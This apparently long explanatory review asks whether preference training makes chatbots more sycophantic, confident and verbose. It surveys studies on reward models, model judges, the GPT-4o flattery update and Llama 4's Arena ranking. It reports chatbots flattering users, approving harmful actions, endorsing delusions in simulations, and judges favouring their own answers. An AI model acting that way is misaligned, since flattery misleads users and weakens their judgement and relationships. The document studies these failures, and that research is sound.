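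Overconfidence may have other causes too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF both hurt calibration, but also notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Developers who train for high benchmark scores therefore encourage guessing. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers. It also cites earlier work in which such models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, so a large rise in those probabilities need not mean an equal rise in the confidence they state to users.

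### How this compares with length

The evidence that preference judging makes answers more confident is considerably weaker than the evidence that it makes them longer. In both cases, a slight preference among raters can become much stronger in a reward model. But RLHF lengthened answers on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, and on one of them, balancing the preferences was enough to stop the growth. No comparable experiment on tone is easy to find. Such an experiment would balance the preference data so that hedged and unhedged answers of equal accuracy won equally often, then check whether the trained chatbot hedged more.

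Exaggeration is easier to recognise in stated confidence than in length. The experiment's chatbot was overconfident because it stated 81% confidence but was right 56% of the time. It was just as overconfident before preference training, so the training didn't cause the problem.

Confidence also has less room to escalate than length does. Stated confidence can't exceed 100%, and an answer with no hedges left can't lose any more. Llama 3's stated confidence was already about 93% before RLHF, so further training could raise it by at most about 7 points, whereas its answers could still double in length.

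## Does preference judging make answers more flattering?

Whether an answer is sycophantic depends on the user as well as on the answer. "You're right" is useful feedback unless the user is wrong, in which case it is flattery. To detect sycophancy, researchers therefore need to know what the user believes and whether it is true. For personal advice, where there may be no correct answer, they usually compare the chatbot's answer with what other people would say.

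Researchers also use the word for several different behaviours. A chatbot may give up a correct answer when the user objects, side with the user's politics, praise weak work, or approve of bad conduct. It can improve on one of these while getting worse on another.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is a major source of the view that raters cause sycophancy. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the human preference data of Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which answer the raters preferred. It was right for 71% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on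 the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the preference for agreement was mild and one of many.

Some of that taste is harmless, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated deserved agreement from undeserved. They had a model grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim called for correction. They applied this to Anthropic's data, to votes from Arena, and to Community Alignment, a collection of judgements from raters in five countries. The table shows how the winning answer compared with the loser:

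| | Winner more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Winner less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. These figures happen to be close to the 60% and 52% preferences in the earlier worked example, where strong optimisation turned them into large increases in flattery. But that example assumed nothing else affected the reward, whereas much of the agreement in these collections was deserved. When users made valid factual claims, agreeable winners outnumbered disagreeable ones by about 14 percentage points in both the Anthropic and Arena data.

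When users were mistaken, the results depended on who was judging. For unsound claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of agreeable answers was 23 points on Arena, 3 points in Anthropic's data and −2 points in Community Alignment. So some groups of raters want flattery on some subjects, but raters in general don't seem to. Preferring agreement when users are right could also lead to flattery indirectly, because a reward model trained on those preferences may learn to reward agreement when users are wrong.

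### Agreeing answers against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would score flattery above the truth. They wrote a short correction for each of 266 common misconceptions. They had a language model write both a longer correction that explained the error and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the short correction 95% of the time.

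That figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the short corrections gave no explanation and might have lost to almost any fuller answer. The agreeing answers were also unusually polished, since the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The agreeing answers usually lost to the corrections that explained the error, although they still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to spot.

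Shapira and colleagues, whose theorems predict when training will increase flattery, looked for the same pattern in newer, publicly available reward models. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then compared the average scores the reward models gave the two groups.

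On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher than answers that corrected them. The share was slightly larger when the user had challenged an earlier reply, and it was similar across reward models of different designs. On the remaining questions, the correction scored higher.

Next, the researchers let an instruction-tuned model answer freely and used best-of-N sampling with the reward model to pick its answers. As N increased, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. Average sycophancy across all the questions could therefore stay the same even though the answers to a third of them had become more sycophantic.

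The agreeing and correcting answers were written on request, and a chatbot's ordinary answers may not fall as clearly into those two groups. Still, the scores predicted what happened to the freely written answers, which came from a different language model. Shapira and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with an RLHF-trained version, which was more sycophantic over the full set of questions.

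### Raters who write their own questions

A rater may prefer an answer that endorses a mistake because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the mistake and thinks the answer is correct. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Technological folie à deux* that raters, like everyone else, prefer information that supports what they already believe, and that RLHF passes this bias on to the chatbot.

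If shared mistakes are an important cause, it should matter whether the people judging the answers also wrote the questions. Someone who asks a question based on a misconception will tend to reward an answer that doesn't correct it, while an independent rater is less likely to share the misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that chatbots trained on the choices of people who wrote their own questions will be more sycophantic than chatbots trained on independent raters' choices.

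They did not test this. A good test would give both kinds of rater the same questions and answers, train a reward model on each set of choices, and compare the results. The existing data offer only hints. Arena's visitors ask their own questions, and Arena had by far the largest margin for agreement with unsound moral claims. But Anthropic's raters also acted as the user, and their margin on such claims was small. The collections also differ in their questions, answers and instructions to raters, which could explain the gap just as well.

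In the misconception experiment, Sharma and colleagues asked people to judge answers to somebody else's misconception. If the conjecture is right, people who held the misconception themselves might have chosen the agreeing answer more often.

### Sycophancy before preference training

A chatbot that flatters users after preference training may already have done so before it. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Two kinds increased: giving more favourable feedback on arguments the user liked, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But both were already present when this training began, so earlier training must have contributed.

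The effect also depended on how the researchers used the reward model. When they used the same one for best-of-N sampling, picking the best of up to 32 answers from an older Claude model, the chatbot repeated users' mistakes about poems less often and became less likely to change its answers to fit users' beliefs. But it was still more sycophantic than when the researchers told the reward model that the user wanted the truth, so the original reward model evidently discouraged flattery less than it could have.

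In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case against blaming raters. They studied three models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters) whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They ran three tests on each copy. The first measured how often the model gave up a correct answer under pressure, and the second measured how often it sided with the user's stated opinions. The third used requests for personal advice and counted replies that validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise.

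The table gives the rate of sycophancy in the raw model, then after instruction tuning, then after preference training:

| | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 66% → 53% → 48% | 78% → 61% → 64% | 59% → 51% → 45% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71% → 92% → 92% | 72% → 80% → 82% | 72% → 85% → 92% |
| Flatters when giving advice | 41% → 77% → 74% | 53% → 84% → 88% | 48% → 75% → 74% |

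Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Counting the decreases as well, the average change was only about 0.3 points. Most of the change came earlier. By the end of instruction tuning, all three models flattered far more when giving advice than the raw models had, but they were less likely to give up a correct answer. (Instruction tuning doesn't deserve the credit for that improvement in SmolLM3. An extra stage of training before it had brought the rate down to about 25%, and instruction tuning then raised it to 53%.)

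The raw models sided with the user more than 70% of the time on a test where 50% would be neutral. The study did not test why, but one possible explanation is that they learn to continue text plausibly. A conversation in which someone describes their politics at length may well continue with a like-minded reply.

Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies agreement with the user. Strengthening it made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic, and OLMo 3 only slightly more so. They then measured how strongly each set of training examples activated the pattern. In the preference data for all three models, winning answers activated it more than losing ones, so the raters' choices did push towards sycophancy. But instruction tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and these activated the pattern about as strongly on average. The four datasets that activated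 it most were all used for instruction tuning.

This is good evidence that sycophancy doesn't need preference training, but raters may still have contributed indirectly. Frontier chatbots that had gone through preference training wrote a sizable part of the instruction-tuning data. A model that learns from their answers could pick up flattery that raters had rewarded in those chatbots. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

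All three models in the study also used DPO or a related method, so the results are weak evidence about heavier training with a separate reward model. Some scores had little room to rise. SmolLM3 already sided with users 92% of the time before preference training, and in the theory of Shapira and colleagues, growth slows as a behaviour becomes nearly universal. OLMo 3 got more sycophantic on all three tests, so the effect of preference training seems to vary with the model and its data.

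### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a flattering chatbot involved a different kind of feedback. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, and it finished the release the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After seeing this behaviour, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

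OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its later account, the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift.

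A user who gives a thumbs-up rates one answer without seeing another, so this is not preference judging in the sense used here. The episode therefore shows that training on users' approval can favour flattery, but not that training on choices between two answers would have done the same. OpenAI hasn't explained what its primary signal consisted of. If that signal included pairwise preferences, they may even have helped to restrain the flattery. The thumbs-up does have the feature that worries Shapira and colleagues, since it normally comes from the person who asked the question.

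Comparisons between answers may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the update. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, usage and preferences in side-by-side comparisons. These users seemed to like the update. The company's other tests of behaviour also generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

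Without figures for each change, outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the new reward. The company's trial users liked the model, yet within days of the full release the company decided it was unacceptable. A short trial can evidently miss what people come to dislike, or what is bad for them.

Some users wanted a warmer chatbot. Yang and colleagues mention the backlash when OpenAI later moved people from GPT-4o to less warm models, which drew protests from those who had come to depend on it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) also found users divided in online discussions of ChatGPT. Some complained that they could no longer trust its praise, and a few lost confidence in their own work when they realised it had been flattering them. Others valued its support and used it as a kind of therapy. People who post about a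 chatbot are not typical users, so the discussions can't show which view is more common.

### Sycophancy in released chatbots

Flattery did not disappear with that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 released models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. Across three sets of prompts, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

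The Decoder describes a case where someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park because there were no bins. The most popular human reply was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

A Reddit forum is not an ideal moral authority, but Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used other human judges. The models they tested also gave approving answers for 47% of actions chosen for being harmful, such as deception and forgery.

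*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. The study sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. The result is evidence that sycophancy is not getting worse, at least in first replies to such questions. It is weaker evidence about what preference judging would do without countermeasures, because some developers now work to suppress sycophancy. OpenAI, for example, began adding tests for it to its release process after the GPT-4o episode.

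Some of the sycophancy in released products also arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving 14 models a profile of the user immediately before the user's message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

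### Do users prefer flattery?

Users generally prefer a flattering chatbot to one that disapproves of them. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

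A neutral chatbot is a fairer comparison, and Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

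But people's preference for flattery seems to have a limit, and ordinary chatbots may already be near it. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann compared a standard chatbot with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's first inclination, and the more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. Users found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though this last result was statistically weak.

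*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Participants' average satisfaction rating was 3.76 for a deliberately objective chatbot and 4.41 for the standard one. Two sycophantic versions did no better than the standard one on respect, satisfaction or trust. If reward models correctly learned that flattery stops improving ratings beyond a certain point, it would level off without any special remedy, as length does when raters want 300-word answers.

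People may also turn against flattery once they notice it. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as much more sycophantic than those designed not to be. Milder flattery seems harder to spot. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the chatbot that took their side as objective, fair or honest.

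### What flattery does to people

The present level of flattery can be called an exaggeration mainly because an answer that users like can still be bad for them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received flattering replies felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 25% in the live conversations and by more in the imagined conflicts. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 10% in the live conversations. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not reduce the effect.

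These experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from disapproving replies making people more contrite. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at seeing that person's point of view than those who had talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that flattery does less harm when compared with neutral advice than with criticism.

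Longer use had small effects. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to talk with one of the three chatbots for three weeks or to a group without a chatbot. At the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot, but did not spend less time with other people.

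For many decisions, the information in an answer may matter more than its slant. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants faced problems such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. The standard chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together and improved accuracy on problems with a correct answer. Extra sycophancy weakened this convergence but did not reverse it. The chatbot still supplied facts and counterarguments, and users may have learned to discount some of its agreement. Most of the 249 researchers the pair surveyed had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

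The danger may be greater for people who are already losing touch with reality. Dohnány and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, describe a possible loop in which a chatbot endorses a delusion, the user becomes more convinced, and the user's next message draws an even stronger endorsement. They demonstrated it in 300 simulated conversations, where one copy of a language model played a paranoid user, another played the chatbot, and each made the other more paranoid. No human users took part, so the simulation can't show how often this happens to real people. The loop would also differ from the escalation in breeding, since it happens within a single conversation and needs no further training.

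## Do side-by-side judging and model judges make the bias worse?

A bias towards long, confident or flattering answers could come from people's tastes, from how developers ask people to judge, or from the models that now often judge in their place. Developers can change the last two fairly easily, by asking for a score for each answer instead of a choice between two, and by choosing who or what judges.

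### Why comparison changes what counts

People sometimes prefer A to B when they see both, but value B more highly when they see only one of them. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a study in which students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both offered the first candidate more, $33,200 against $31,200. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the second offered more, $32,700 against $26,800.

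Hsee and colleagues say this happens because some features are harder to judge on their own than others. The students knew what a good grade was, but not whether 70 programs was a lot. When they saw 70 next to 10, the difference was obvious, and they gave the number of programs more weight.

Answer length seems easier to compare than to judge on its own. Few readers could say whether 230 tokens is too long for an answer about why adults don't roll out of bed, but anyone can see that it is longer than the 100-token answer beside it. A ring judge may likewise find it hard to say whether a lone Borzoi is too tall, but easy to see which of two is taller.

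The extra weight isn't always a mistake. In another example, people valued a music dictionary with 20,000 entries and a torn cover above an intact one with 10,000 entries, but only when they saw both. The number of entries may well matter more than the cover. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) argues that the number of entries may not matter more, since a bigger dictionary is heavier and slower to search. It also warns that sellers can exploit such comparisons by advertising impressive but unimportant numbers.

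Judging one thing at a time can also distort judgments. Hsee (1998) found that when people saw only one set of dinnerware, those shown 24 intact pieces valued their set more highly than those shown the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) asks whether either way of judging is reliable.

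A reference point can help. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment with two CD players in which the reversal disappeared once people knew the normal range for sound distortion. For raters, the equivalent might be a note on the usual length of a good answer to that kind of question. A maximum height in a breed standard gives ring judges the same kind of reference point.

### Scoring answers one at a time

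In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested the two formats with four open models as judges. They used questions from MT-Bench, a standard test, and answers from six older chatbots. After a judge had chosen between two answers, the researchers had another model rewrite the losing one and asked the judge again. Each rewrite was more assertive, more complex and learned, or more polite and accommodating, but was supposed to keep the same facts.

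The judges changed their preference about 35% of the time. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference implied by the scores changed only 9% of the time. The three kinds of rewrite had almost the same effect, and judges with 70 billion or more parameters were no more consistent than judges with 3 billion.

Some of the rewrites may really have been better, because OpenAI's o3-mini, which wrote them, was more capable than the chatbots that wrote the originals. A second experiment avoids most of this problem. The researchers wrote requests that each had three formatting rules a program could check, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs". They told the judges to consider only the formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie when both answers obeyed every rule. Judges that scored answers separately gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs, but judges that compared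 them declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time.

The researchers then made some answers break the rules while sounding assertive. Judges comparing two answers often chose the assertive rule-breaker, especially if it broke only one or two rules. Judges scoring answers separately were about as accurate as before.

All those ties might protect a chatbot from the bias, depending on how the developer handles them. Suppose judges pick the flattering answer 60% of the time when they must choose. When they score each answer separately, 90% of pairs tie, the flattering answer wins 6% and the plain one wins 4%. If the developer discards the ties, the flattering answer still wins 60% of the remaining pairs, and the reward model learns the same bias. If the developer counts each tie as half a win for both answers, the flattering answer's share of wins falls to 51%. At β = 10, training would then raise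 flattery from 20% to 27%, compared with 94% in the earlier worked example.

Ties can also hide real differences in quality. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better format depends on the pairs. They used 319 trap pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but does not, and 1,131 ordinary human judgements from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each model judge agreed with people:

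| | Trap pairs, separate scores | Trap pairs, direct choice | Ordinary pairs, separate scores | Ordinary pairs, direct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Side-by-side comparison made every judge worse on the traps but better on ordinary pairs. On the traps, scores fell by 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 for GPT-4o, so the harm may be small for today's stronger models. Tripathi and colleagues did not find that the harm was smaller for larger models, but all their judges were weaker than the best current ones.

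Other researchers favour comparison. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes comparisons as generally more stable and closer to human judgement than separate scores. Part of this advantage may come from how judges use the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites an earlier study in which most of the separate scores for research papers were 6 or 7. In its own tests, comparison lost its advantage after an adjustment for where the scores fell, so it had not ranked the papers any better.

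Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, add that model judges contradict themselves mostly when two texts are close in quality, which does little damage to a ranking. These close calls matter more in training than in choosing the best chatbot, because a judge that usually favours the longer of two nearly equal answers can teach a reward model to reward length.

These experiments all used model judges. A similar test on people, with the same answers in both formats, is hard to find. Separate scoring doesn't remove people's biases altogether, since the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study scored answers individually and still gave assertive ones slightly higher marks. The thumbs-up ratings behind GPT-4o's flattery were also given to single answers.

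### Grading before ranking

Many dog shows outside the United States combine individual grading with side-by-side ranking. The Fédération Cynologique Internationale (FCI) is a federation of national kennel clubs that includes most of Europe's. At its shows, the judge first grades each adult dog against the breed standard as excellent, very good, good or sufficient, then ranks the best ones. The judge can grade any number of dogs in a class as excellent, including all or none of them.

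Grading each dog before ranking it may not restrain judges much. In principle, a 27-inch Labrador should lose its "excellent" before the judge compares it with its rivals. But if most dogs get the top grade, the ranking still decides between them. The judge also remembers the dogs already graded, and Hsee and colleagues note that this makes separate judgements partly comparative.

Grading also cannot restrain a feature that is part of the standard. The Swiss kennel club belongs to the FCI, yet the heads of Swiss St Bernards kept moving towards the written ideal. It is hard to find any study that compares exaggeration under the two systems.

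Jeong and colleagues tried something similar with model judges. Their judge first assessed each answer without seeing the other, then read both assessments and chose the better answer. On the trap pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with people from 36% to 54%, and GPT-4o mini's from 68% to 78%, about the same as with separate scores. GPT-4o's agreement hardly changed. On ordinary pairs, the method kept most of the advantage of comparing answers side by side.

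Judging each answer alone seems to help a judge act on flaws it can already identify. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts from side-by-side comparisons. In 64, the judge accurately described the weakness of the answer it then chose. In one case, the task was to write a witty headline summarising an article about spinach and intelligence. The judge noted that "Spinach It To Win" might seem exaggerated, then preferred it to the headline people had chosen.

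*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence from two collections of answers judged by GPT-4. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each answer on four qualities, including honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average won. Winning answers were 13% longer than losing ones. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 gave only an overall preference, and winning answers were 36% longer. The two collections used answers from different models, though, so the scoring method may not explain all of the gap.

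### Model judges compared with people

A model judge's preferences may also differ from those of the people it replaces. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people judged pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. In the jargon test, for example, a plain statement that exercise helps keep blood pressure healthy became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

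To make each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to have less. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that both answers would have any side effects of rewriting. They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged every pair. For vagueness, where the questions were about language research, the researchers were the three judges.

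They tested four reward models and three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Averaged over the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. Their choices on lists matched people's fairly well, because both tended to choose answers with lists.

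Some disagreement was unavoidable because people also disagreed with one another, so the researchers measured how strongly each feature predicted the verdicts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the answer with more of the feature always won, and −1 that it always lost. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so answers with more of these features tended to do slightly worse with people and moderately better with the reward model.

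The reward models were trained on data in which answers with some of these features did win more often. When only one of two answers had the feature, raters chose the one with a list 65.5% of the time and the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Raters may have liked other qualities that often come with technical words, such as expertise. In the test pairs, the jargon came without extra expertise, and people mostly rejected it.

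A small amount of data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues added pairs in which the answer with a list won to a reward model's training data. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to fix the reward models by changing their training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added the feature to the losing answer, and kept the same winner. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some ordinary examples mixed in for lists and jargon, cut the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

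Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. Disagreement over sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, and over lists from 12.6% to 17.3%, though both increases could be due to chance. The reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so there was no excess to remove. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the repaired reward models, so the effect on chatbots' answers is unknown.

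### Do raters like flattery after all?

The three model judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, but they also chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

This weakens the claim that raters in general like flattery. The people in this experiment don't seem to have had much preference either way. The reported agreement score implies that all three judges of a sycophancy pair agreed about 22% of the time, compared with 25% for three coin tosses.

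But the test was mild, since the researchers had told GPT-4o to make the answers more agreeable without overdoing it. The answers also flattered an imaginary person who asked questions such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People may respond differently when a chatbot agrees with their own opinions. Arena's voters, who ask their own questions, did favour agreement with unsound moral claims, so the results fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about independent raters.

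Replacing such raters with a model judge could therefore add flattery that the raters would not have rewarded. In the earlier example, 20% of the base model's answers flatter the user. Raters who choose flattery half the time would leave that share unchanged. A judge that chooses flattery 80% of the time would raise the share to 50% at β = 1 and to 80% at β = 2, if nothing else affected the reward.

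Reward models don't necessarily have the same problem. The four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did. Their developers had trained them on carefully selected data from a mixture of datasets. The result for model judges covers only three models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ.

### Judges that prefer their own work

Model judges may also favour their own answers, faults included. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. They show an overcrowded graph by Claude Fable 5.1 next to a clean, simple one by an Epoch designer. If a model that makes cluttered graphs also preferred them as a judge, training on its verdicts would produce more clutter.

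Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answer may actually be better. To control for this, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank a model gave its own answer to a medical question with the rank a panel of other models gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the panel did, and favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding authors' names would not help much.

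A judge may also pick its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by checking how the judge treated answers from another model of similar ability. On a set of maths problems, the correction removed almost all of the average self-preference across 11 models. On a broad multiple-choice test, 7 of the 11 still showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

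More capable model judges may not be fairer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce judges' preference for their own output and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). But *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that models judging stories only slightly favoured those written by models from their own family.

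Self-preference alone should not cause endless growth. A judge that favours answers resembling its own will move a chatbot towards its style, but the effect should fade once the styles match. Continued growth is more likely if the judge also prefers answers slightly longer than its own and developers keep replacing the judge with each newly trained model.

### Correcting the rankings

A biased judge also distorts leaderboards and developers' incentives. Tripathi and colleagues took the three lowest-ranked chatbots in a comparison and made their answers more assertive. All three rose considerably in the rankings when answers were compared directly, but the ranks changed less when answers were scored separately.

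Leaderboards can keep the comparisons and correct for known biases afterwards. One way is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(s_A - s_B) + \gamma (x_A - x_B)]}}$$

Here s is the strength of a chatbot, x is the amount of some feature in its answer, such as length, and γ measures how much that feature sways the judges. The leaderboard estimates all of these from the votes and then ranks chatbots by s alone. Suppose chatbot A beats B 65% of the time when A's answer is much longer, and 45% of the time when A's is shorter by the same amount. The formula predicts that A would win 55% of the time if the answers were equally long.

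AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, adopted a correction of this kind in 2024. Yann Dubois and colleagues, who designed it, showed why it was needed by changing only the instructions to one GPT-4 model. The model won 22.9% of comparisons when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it to be detailed. With the correction, the range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

Human voters are also biased towards longer answers. In the Arena data that Zhang and colleagues analysed, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. In August 2024, Arena introduced style control, which corrects for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Of these, length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B moved up, while GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two smaller models that had ranked surprisingly high, moved down.

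If voters prefer longer answers because they contain more useful detail, style control takes away some deserved credit. It also doesn't correct for features that nobody has counted, such as a confident tone or praise for the user.

### Llama 4 on Arena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised an Arena score that put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version, unavailable for download, that Meta described as optimised for conversation. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, and many of its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. Arena updated its rules and said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference.

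When Arena later tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. Meta has not explained in detail how the two versions differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from length, tone or better answers. Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting but not for emojis or enthusiasm, had lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only a small part of its success with voters.

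## What happens when a bias is corrected?

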